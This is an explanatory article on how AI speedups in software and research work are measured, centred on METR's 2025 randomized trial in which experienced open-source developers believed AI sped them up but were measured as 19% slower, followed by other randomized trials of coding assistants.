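# Self-reported and experimentally measured AI speedups in software and research work

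## What a claimed speedup can mean

After a randomized trial in 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had cut the time their tasks took by 20%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found from the recorded times that AI had instead increased task time by 19%.

Software developers now work with AI assistants, which suggest code, and coding agents, which edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes over many steps. AI companies and their staff report large gains from these tools. The companies also use them to build their next AI systems, so the true size of the gain matters for predicting how soon AI could do much of AI research by itself. Some of the disagreement about its size is real, but some arises because people use the same name for different quantities.

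### Quantities that go by the name of speedup

Some companies report the share of their code that AI wrote, which doesn't measure how long the work took. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says nobody knows how to convert that share into a speedup for engineers. Its author guessed that even at 90% the speedup would be less than a factor of two, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. The share also depends on which code is counted. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, he estimated around 50% for code merged into the shared codebase and probably nearer 90% with one-off scripts included.

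The share of code written by AI is only loosely connected to the speedup. According to *EngThrive* (2026), an article on measuring developer productivity, the average developer spends about 15% of the day writing new code. If AI did all of that writing instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, AI would write 100% of the code, but the same work would take 85% of the time, a speedup of 1.18. AI can also help with testing and debugging, so the real speedup might be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the share of code alone.

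Lines of code have a longer history as a measure. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), managers adopted them because they were easy to count, and kept them despite old complaints about padding because a program's size tracks the effort behind it well enough to support cost models. AI presumably weakens that link, since a person can now produce a longer program with little extra work. At one organization in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), AI-written code went from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, about 45 times the old rate, and the practitioner who reported this had no way to measure what the lines were worth in money.

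Counting pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review, has similar problems. Developers can split the same work into more, smaller requests. Requests also vary in importance. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives the example of ten pull requests in a day, nine of them minor documentation updates and one a critical infrastructure change. Counts can also increase for reasons unrelated to AI. At Microsoft, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of mandatory remote work in 2020.

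Time per task comes closest to what most people mean by speed, but researchers have measured it in so many ways that their results are rarely directly comparable. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts. For completion time alone, some papers reported seconds or hours, others reported percentage changes, and others relied on rating scales or interviews. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare the direction of such findings but not their size. They also found that results based on perception were more often positive than objective ones. Some of the rating scales could hardly register harm, because a developer who disagrees that AI improved their productivity may mean either that nothing changed or that things got worse.

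Output per person is what someone gets done in a week or a quarter, and it can't be calculated from the speedup on one task alone. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows that if AI makes some tasks β times as fast, and those tasks used to take up a share s of working time, total output rises by a factor between 1/((1 − s) + s/β) and β, depending on how well one kind of work substitutes for another. Suppose the tasks used to fill 10% of the day and are now five times as fast. If the other work has to increase in proportion (because every feature needs review and documentation, for example), output rises by only 8.7%. If the person keeps spending 10% of the day on the faster tasks, it rises by 17.5%. If those tasks could replace everything else the person does, it would rise by 400%. An increase in one person's output can also take up colleagues' time, when they have to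 review and maintain the extra code.

A large speedup on a task may add little value. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), the research nonprofit behind the 2025 trial, asked separately about value, which it defined as what the worker, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

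Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports several of these quantities. AI wrote over 80% of merged code, engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and research staff estimated in a poll that their output was about four times what it would be without AI. Inferring a speedup from the fifth of the code that people still write would give a factor of five. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

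### The missing comparison

A speedup compares the time a task took with AI to the time it would have taken without AI, and nobody observes both times. A developer who has fixed a bug with AI cannot fix it again without AI as if for the first time.

A self-report relies on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. A comparison with last year's work uses real data instead, but the tasks, staff and codebase have changed since then. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can also mislead, because enthusiasts may have been faster to begin with or may do work that suits the tools. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the groups being compared, or between the people or tasks in a study and those left out.

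In a randomized trial, chance decides who or what gets AI. Becker and colleagues asked each developer for a list of real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and a forecast of how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each issue. With enough issues, the two groups are about equally hard on average, so a difference in average time that is too large to be chance can be attributed to AI. Because the developers defined their tasks before the flip, wordier code or tasks split into several pieces could not inflate the result, as they can in trials that count lines of code or pull requests.

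Researchers can also randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR (2026) compared the two designs in a February update on a follow-up trial. When tasks are randomized, developers can leave out the ones they don't want to do without AI. Randomizing people reduces that problem, but it makes it harder to recruit those who refuse to give up AI at all, and it detects effects less reliably. Neither design directly measures effects on people who don't take part. Still, there may be no substitute for a randomized trial when measuring time saved. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), which relies on pull request records, says that only such a trial could measure it, but adds that trials have problems of their own.

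Trial results usually come with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range around the estimated effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers used the same method repeatedly and its assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. For the 2025 trial, the interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

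Those percentages refer to time, while company claims tend to be multiples of speed. The multiple is the old time divided by the new time. A task that takes 20% less time is done at 1/0.80, or 1.25 times, the original speed, and one that takes 19% more time is done at 1/1.19, or 0.84 times. Taking 50% less time doubles the speed, and taking 80% less multiplies it by five, so when savings are large, small differences in the percentage become large differences in the multiple. Converting an average saving also doesn't give the average multiple. If AI halves one person's time and doesn't change another's, the average saving is 25%, which converts to 1.33 times the speed, but the average of their two multiples is 1.5.

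### Three kinds of uplift

Even with perfect measurement, "how many times faster does AI make you?" has more than one correct answer, because people change what they do once some of it becomes cheap. Task substitution is this shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made cheap, including some that nobody would otherwise have done. METR's note *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) uses "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises productivity, and separates three versions of it:

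- Uplift on old tasks: how many times faster a person can do, with AI, the tasks they chose before AI existed.
- Uplift on new tasks: how many times longer the tasks they choose now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value: how much more valuable their total work becomes once they have rearranged their time.

The note gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

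The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, an uplift of 50%. For value one needs a rule for what the work is worth, and the note supposes the square root of documents times pull requests, which rewards having some of both. By that rule the day's value goes from 4 to about 5.66, a rise of about 41%. (The rule also explains why the engineer doesn't move any time around: under it, an even split of hours is always best, whatever each task costs.)

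The three figures are fairly close together here because AI only halved the time a pull request takes. If a pull request took five hours before AI and one hour after, the figures would be further apart.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
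| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours: +33% | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours: +67% |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 ÷ 4: +41% | 4 ÷ 1.79: +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours: +50% | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours: +200% |

An engineer in the right-hand column could truthfully claim to be 1.67 times as fast or three times as fast, depending on which day's tasks they had in mind. METR guesses that survey respondents at Anthropic tend to think of their new tasks, which would make their reported speedups larger than the gain in value.

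In both columns, old-task uplift is the smallest figure and new-task uplift the largest, with the gain in value in between. The engineer's options in the first version show why. With AI, they could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, producing 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 5.33. They chose four documents and eight pull requests, worth 5.66, so the gain in value has to be at least the old-task figure. Before AI, they could have done the new mix on a smaller scale, producing 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, worth 3.77. They chose four of each, worth 4. Their output with AI is worth 50% more than that smaller version of the new mix, so it is worth less than 50% more than what they actually produced before AI.

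Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the general case, which goes back to the economist A. A. Konüs's 1924 work on the cost of living. They assume that AI makes no task slower and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. More important in practice, they also assume that people spend their time where it produces the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task.

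The trial result at the top of this section is a reason to doubt the last of these, since those developers were wrong even about whether AI helped. Suppose our engineer is wrong too, and AI halves the time for documents but does nothing for pull requests. Believing the reverse, the engineer moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests, so the new day has four documents and six pull requests. Old-task uplift is still 33%, but new-task uplift falls to 25% because more of the day goes to work that AI doesn't speed up. The gain in value by the square-root rule is 22%, below both of the supposed bounds. METR acknowledges that the ordering can reverse in this way. It also lists other causes: people may use AI now in order to learn it for later, and there is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks.

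Even when people judge accurately, the bounds can be too wide to help. METR's survey report gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it. Old-task uplift is exactly 1, because the academic's old week didn't include a website. The gain in value could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 3.9, but it is probably small, since the academic never thought a website was worth three weeks' work.

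METR calls jobs of this kind Cadillac tasks, and Cunningham and Whitfill show that for these tasks, new-task uplift can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. One of the two started building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. Apps that would have taken him months now took minutes, which could feel like a huge increase in productivity. But he had done almost no such programming before, which suggests that the apps had never been worth much to him relative to the time they would have taken.

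This problem partly affects randomized trials too, because their participants choose tasks in a world where AI already exists. METR thinks it plausible that developers in its own trials chose tasks based partly on how long they took before AI and partly on how long they take with it, which would put the measured effect between old-task and new-task uplift. This probably matters little for the 2025 trial, because the developers did not seem to change which tasks they took on in response to AI. The change in completion time is therefore a reasonable guide to the change in value.

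## The 2025 METR trial in which AI slowed developers down

Most earlier experiments had found that AI helps programmers, but Becker and colleagues saw weaknesses in them. Some had used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which require no knowledge of an existing codebase and probably resemble much of the code that language models were trained on. Others had followed real work but measured output by counting lines of code or pull requests. METR wanted to measure how much time AI saves experienced people on their ordinary work. It told participants that it particularly wanted to know when AI might greatly speed up AI research and so create a feedback loop.

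### Developers, projects and tasks

METR looked for open-source contributors through its professional networks, Reddit forums and GitHub searches. Fifty-one people filled in a first survey. According to Becker and colleagues, METR kept about 20 who had contributed a lot to their project and had enough time, and several of these dropped out early for unrelated reasons. METR also stopped collecting work from three developers and excluded their tasks from the results, two because their projects had paused indefinitely and one because of widespread cheating.

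The 16 developers in the final data typically had more than a decade of experience as software engineers. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to it. The projects included scikit-learn and Transformers, two popular machine-learning libraries, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. Reviewers on these projects set high standards for accepting changes.

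Each developer listed work they wanted to do anyway, and METR asked them to split anything large into tasks of two hours or less. About half of the tasks were already on the projects' own lists of issues. After the coin flips, the developers could work through their tasks in any order. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, at an average of two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour and decided against a bonus for each finished task, because that might have led them to split their work further or lower their standards.

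On AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none at all. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could use search engines. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, and METR supplied subscriptions to those who needed one. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR trained each developer in a half-hour call until they could prompt the agent on their own code, accept its changes and undo them.

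For each task, the developers reported the time they actively spent preparing a pull request and making any changes a reviewer asked for, excluding time spent waiting for the reviewer. They also typically recorded their screens, so METR could check the reported times and whether the developers followed the rules.

### From reported times to 19%

A simple comparison of averages gives a much larger slowdown, with tasks taking 34% longer when AI was allowed, but it is distorted because those tasks were also a little harder. Before the coin flips, the developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that later allowed it, and 106 minutes for the rest. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

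Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression that compares tasks with the same forecast:

log T = a + b·AI + d·log F + e

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and e covers everything else that affects the time. Because the equation is in logarithms, exp(b) is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. The published result, that tasks took 19% longer with AI, corresponds to a b of about 0.17, since exp(0.17) is about 1.19. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flips, so the flips cannot have influenced F. Including F makes the estimate more precise because the forecasts predict a good deal of the variation in task length.

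The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and their predictions were further off than the developers' own. The experts had read a description of the trial's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. METR offered them up to $50, or up to $100 for about a third of them, depending on how close their predictions were.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Equivalent speed |
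|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 1.64 times |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 1.61 times |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter | 1.32 times |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter | 1.25 times |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 0.84 times |

The trial gives stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time with AI, so its lower end is close to zero but far from the 20% saving the developers believed in. METR (2025) says it considered titling its main chart after the misjudgment instead of the slowdown, partly because it expected the misjudgment to hold in more settings. It kept the slowdown in the title because it trusted the measurement. METR also thought it especially important to report the result plainly because it was in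 some tension with METR's earlier finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was growing rapidly.

The data on individual developers are much weaker. According to Becker and colleagues, three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but each one's estimate rests on about 15 tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reported that the interval for his own speedup ran from −200% to 40%. He didn't think this clearly proved his memory of the experience wrong. He objected mainly to how some readers might generalize the result.

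### Where the time went

METR had people label how the developers spent their time in 128 screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. The recordings covered 143 hours, or 29% of all the time worked. METR then removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or large mismatches with the reported time, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They spent the difference on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on these tasks, and waiting took about 4%. Because tasks took longer with AI, the same share of time was more minutes than it would have been without AI. Newman (2025), a software engineer who had early access to the study, corrected for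 this in his review, *Not So Fast*, and found that testing, debugging and managing the code took roughly the same number of minutes either way. Developers saved a moderate amount of time on research and coding, but spent more than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing.

The researchers told Newman that this breakdown was missing many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns. METR had labelled the shorter recordings first because labelling was expensive.

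The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. A rejected suggestion still takes time, because the developer has to write a prompt, wait, read the result and perhaps test it before rejecting it. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and solved it by hand. Accepted code also took work. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, 56% said they often made major changes to it, and 75% said they read every line.

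### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They judged five to be likely contributors, six unlikely and ten unclear, based on surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They warned that the trial was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably, so the list is better read as a set of plausible explanations.

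The first likely factor is over-optimism about AI. Nobody had to use it, so developers who wanted to finish quickly and could tell when it was slowing them down should have done no worse than without it. They still used it in about 84% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed. Over-optimism explains why they kept using AI, but it can't fully explain the slowdown, because AI also had to be unhelpful on many tasks for this misjudgment to slow them down.

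The developers' familiarity with their code probably left AI less to contribute. In the second half of the trial, METR asked them to rate, before each task, their experience with that kind of work and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had a lot of experience and on tasks for which they expected to need little documentation. One developer said that a task using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control system Git would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another thought an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

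The size and complexity of the projects likely contributed to the slowdown too, though Becker and colleagues relied more on the developers' own accounts for this factor. One developer complained that the AI had made strange changes in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another found that it had trouble editing large files. Becker and colleagues also noted that earlier trials with large speedups used small, new projects, but those trials differed from this one in many other ways.

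The fourth factor is the low reliability of the AI's output. The main evidence for it is the acceptance rate and the clean-up work. The fifth is the unwritten knowledge that people build up about a codebase. One developer explained that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The model lacked this information, and the developer found this kind of context very hard to supply. The effect of unwritten knowledge is difficult to separate from those of familiarity and project size, because the trial had no comparison group of developers who were new to the same projects.

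The evidence against the six unlikely factors is fairly direct:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Developers who used comparable editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI |
| Developers broke the rules or ignored the AI | AI use appeared in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of no-AI tasks, and was absent from 16.4% of AI-allowed recordings |
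| Developers left certain tasks unfinished | They failed to finish 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI-allowed ones; developers who finished everything took 21% longer with AI |
| The reported times were biased | On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by reported time |
| The result depended on the statistical method | Four alternative methods also gave a slowdown |
| The models were out of date | Developers mostly used models that were at the frontier at the time |

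About 12% of the tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review time with an average. They also tested extreme assumptions, adding an hour to every such task in one condition and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 23% when they added the hour to tasks where AI was allowed, and 14% when they added it to tasks where it was not.

Of the ten unclear factors, the possibility that people did more work with AI matters most for interpreting the result. Developers added 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. If the extra code was useful, some of the extra time went into useful work. But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and automatically generated files make line counts very noisy. The researchers told Newman that they noticed at most a slight tendency towards more tests and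 comments when they read through the changes. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks also had a smaller slowdown than those who said it hadn't, although expansion should have made the slowdown larger.

Lower quality doesn't seem to explain much either. After review, the developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between the two sets of pull requests.

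Some participants may have used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about it. In Newman's breakdown, developers who said they had used AI as normal accounted for only 70 of the tasks, while those who said they were experimenting accounted for 119 and those who said they used as much AI as possible accounted for 57. AI slowed the first group down less, so overuse could explain part of the 19% slowdown. But even that group showed no sign of the speedup that the developers had expected.

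The remaining unclear factors could have increased or reduced the measured slowdown. Developers chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips, so they might have saved the no-AI tasks for when they had more energy, though none of them reported doing so. The tasks were shorter than their usual work and probably better defined, which may help an AI but also helps an expert. Cursor typically draws only a few thousand tokens (pieces of text) from a model. Becker and colleagues noted that running many attempts in parallel and selecting the best might work better, but they had no evidence on whether it would have saved these developers time.

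### Why the developers misjudged their speed

Developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual time at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the others. They also had some sense of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank as the predicted time saving grew, and disappeared on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least 33%. The times developers reported after the work gave nearly the same slowdown as the recordings did. They mainly misjudged how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI.

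The developers had little chance of learning from experience that AI slowed them down. METR asked for their overall estimate once, in an exit survey, as a single factor covering all their tasks. A developer with 15 tasks, each done only once, can hardly detect a change of 20% in either direction. If one developer's tasks vary about as much as all 246 tasks in the study, a rough calculation from the published interval gives a range for that developer from about a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. Data this noisy could hardly correct a wrong belief, which would explain why the developers' estimate after the study was so close to their forecast. It doesn't explain why the forecast was too optimistic, or why outside experts made a larger error in the same direction.

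One conjecture is that people mistake reduced effort for saved time. Newman suggested that reviewing and correcting code is often easier than writing it, and that developers can relax or do other things while they wait for the AI. Some participants told Becker and colleagues that tasks felt like less effort with AI, but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. The researchers thought misjudged productivity alone was unlikely to explain this, so the developers presumably valued something about the tool besides speed. This evidence does not show that the developers based their time estimates on effort.

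The recordings suggest that developers spent far too little time waiting to explain the error, even if they didn't count waiting as work. To experience 1.19 units of time as 0.80, a developer would have to overlook about a third of the time spent on AI-allowed tasks. Waiting took up 4% of the time on these tasks, and forgetting all the time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output would add only another 9%. Extra idle time would raise the total somewhat, and the true total might be larger because the recordings underrepresent long tasks, but it would have to be much larger to reach a third.

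In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, an interview with the trial's lead author, Patrick McKenzie brought up flow, the state of deep concentration in which programmers lose track of time. Flow doesn't easily explain this gap, because developers reported the lengths of their tasks accurately enough, and it isn't clear why flow would distort their sense of time more with AI than without it. Becker wondered whether some developers had been more absorbed in a problem when they worked without writing prompts, but he said he had no evidence for this.

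*Is AI Slowing Us Down?* quotes Quentin Anthony, a participant who did get faster with AI, as saying that it is easy to optimize for "perceived enjoyment rather than time-to-solution". This might explain why people keep using a tool that slows them down, but it is one developer's impression of his colleagues. According to Fortune, another participant, Philipp Burckhardt, wrote that AI might not have helped him as much as he had expected, or might even have hampered him.

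Becker told McKenzie that, given the size of the trial, he would call self-reports unreliable rather than systematically too optimistic. Some people propose measuring how much AI speeds up AI research by asking the researchers, and he thought the trial was a reason not to put much faith in those numbers.

### Objections and replies

The trial had only 16 developers. Its main confidence interval reflects variation between tasks and treats them as separate observations even when the same person did them. Becker and colleagues also calculated intervals that account for differences between developers. Two of these methods gave similar results, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the lower end of the main interval is a slowdown of only 2%, a wider one could include zero. METR did not choose its developers at random from a larger population, so no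 interval calculated from this sample measures how AI affects developers in general.

The participants unavoidably knew when they had AI, so they might have worked extra hard on the no-AI tasks to outdo it. Newman argued that this effect should fade as the novelty wears off, and that the data contain no sign of such a decline.

More than half of the participants had never used Cursor before. In a July 2025 blog post, software developer Simon Willison wrote that he suspected AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect, and that the developers were still learning during the trial.

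Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied, and Willison added his points to the post. Rush argued that lack of practice doesn't explain why this trial came out differently, because some earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools. More than 90% of the participants had reasonable experience with prompting language models, the only kind of experience most outside reviewers had worried about before the results came in. The expert forecasters also knew how much experience the developers had, and still expected large time savings. More practice could even create a misleading speedup, if people who rely on AI for a long time get worse at working without it.

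The data give only limited support for a learning curve. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference between developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks for each developer made little difference. But most participants ended the study with no more than 50 hours of Cursor use. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial couldn't test.

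Willison also pointed to the one developer who, according to the original analysis, had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and was faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down. When Becker and colleagues included his tasks, the estimated time saving for developers with more than 50 hours fell from roughly 25% to roughly zero.

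The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* identifies the first of these two developers as Anthony, whose tasks took 38% less time with AI. He credited his result to how he uses the tools. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), he limits his time with a model, starts new chats often and picks different models for different jobs. He finds models good at writing tests but poor at low-level code such as programs for graphics chips. His advice might well be right, but one person's result can't confirm it. With 16 developers and noisy individual estimates, a few would probably appear much faster with AI even if the tools affected everyone equally.

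Becker and colleagues accept the objection that the setting was unusual. Becker described it to McKenzie as "extremely weird", because the developers were so skilled and knew such large, old codebases so well. The team said their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and they didn't claim that their sample represents most software work. For AI companies, the unusual setting could matter in either direction. Newman noted that some of their work, such as coding a small training experiment, suits AI tools much better than these projects did.

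The result is also specific to early 2025, since most of the tasks date from February and March, before the release of models such as Claude 4 Opus. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using state-of-the-art models when many studies still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was soon surpassed. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable or faster AI could speed up even these developers. They had preliminary evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the core of a task on several of the projects, though typically without all the required tests, documentation and formatting.

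Recruitment may have biased the trial against AI, since developers who depend on it had reason to avoid a study that would bar them from using it on half of their tasks. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not take part again because of the restriction. This selection bias became a much bigger problem in the follow-up trial that METR started in August 2025.

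## Other randomized trials, from large speedups to none

The best-known randomized trials of AI coding tools outside METR mostly found that people work faster with them, with estimates ranging from a few percent faster to more than twice as fast. These trials tested code completion or chat assistants, which do much less than current coding agents. The trials from before 2025 are a poor guide to the size of today's gains, but they help explain why trials disagree.

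### Tasks set by the researchers

The largest speedup comes from the oldest trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial from May and June 2022 in which freelance programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript. Of the 95 participants, 45 chosen at random could use GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. The freelancers averaged six years of coding experience, and most lived in India or Pakistan. They started from a skeleton program and finished when their code passed twelve automated tests, which they could read in advance. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

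People took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 55.8% less time, or 2.26 times the speed, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89% less time. All four people who took more than five hours were in the group without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. More people in the group without Copilot didn't finish, so if those who didn't finish would have been slow, the trial probably understates the time saved.

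Peng and colleagues also asked participants how much Copilot helped. The average estimate was a 35% gain in productivity, below the measured time saving of 55.8%, so self-reports don't always err upwards. This is much weaker evidence of misjudgment than METR's, however, because the 35% averages over both groups, and the people without Copilot had seen only a one-minute demonstration video before they guessed. The estimate might also have been about right, since 35% is inside the confidence interval for the measured saving. If participants meant 1.35 times the speed, that would be 26% less time, which is also inside the interval.

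Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, note that the trial featured in marketing but never appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

A later experiment at ANZ Bank, with about 100 participants, also found a large gain on short Python exercises. Borg and colleagues report that people with Copilot completed the tasks 42.3% faster, while *Dear Diary* (2024), another study of AI coding tools at work, describes the same result as a 42.36% productivity boost. Copilot made people 1.73 times as fast if the figure refers to time saved, or 1.42 times as fast if it refers to productivity.

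Paradis, Grey and colleagues at Google recruited 96 of the company's software engineers in June and July 2024 for a task meant to be closer to real work (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer received ten files containing 474 lines of code and had to add a service that logs messages. They had to search Google's codebase, write and edit code, and update the tests until they all passed. The engineers knew the company's tools but had never seen these files. Half could use three AI features: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new location, and a window for requesting changes in plain English.

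The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average and the others took 114. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) in a test on the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to a few very long sessions. The paper's report of this test gives the larger average to the AI group, but the labels are presumably swapped, since the paper's other figures show that group as faster.

Part of the raw difference probably came from who was in each group. By chance, 44% of the engineers with AI said they programmed for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of those without it. Engineers who programmed that much took 32% less time on the task after the researchers accounted for AI use. When Paradis and colleagues adjusted for programming hours, seniority and previous use of AI tools, they estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more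 (p = 0.086). The interval therefore just includes no effect. The researchers also acknowledged a possible bias from evaluating their own team's tools, which they couldn't easily give to outsiders because the tools exist only inside Google.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found no clear time saving. They gave 52 programmers two short exercises using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions to both exercises. The researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They registered their plan in advance, told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid each person a flat $150.

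Anthropic reported average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). AI may still have saved time. A rough calculation from the p-value and these rounded averages gives an interval from about 27% less time with AI to 11% more, which includes Google's 21% saving. Everyone with AI finished both exercises within the trial's 35-minute limit, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so their recorded times probably understate how long they would have needed.

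Recordings showed that some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Only 16 of the 25 people with usable recordings asked it to write code. The four who left all the coding to it were the fastest group, at 19.5 minutes. Four others who kept asking it to find or check errors averaged 31 minutes. Because the participants chose how to use the assistant, this comparison doesn't show that their methods caused the difference.

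An earlier pilot by Shen and Tamkin with 20 people found a significant speedup on the same exercises. Participants without AI lost time on basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of them finished. The researchers then added syntax hints for everyone. AI may have helped in the pilot largely by saving people from looking up syntax they had forgotten, though a trial this small can also produce a large difference by chance.

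### Ordinary work at three companies

Researchers who set a task can time it precisely, but the task may suit AI better or worse than a developer's usual work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analysing trials of developers doing their usual jobs. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week.

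| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Early access to Copilot | Random 50% | Random 61% | Everyone, in random order |
| Change in pull requests for Copilot users | 27% more | 18% more | 54% more |
| Approximate 95% interval | 2% to 53% more | 19% fewer to 55% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |

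Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. The researchers combined the three results, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, and found a 26.08% increase in pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates are imprecise despite the thousands of participants because output varies so much, with a typical developer completing no pull requests in most weeks.

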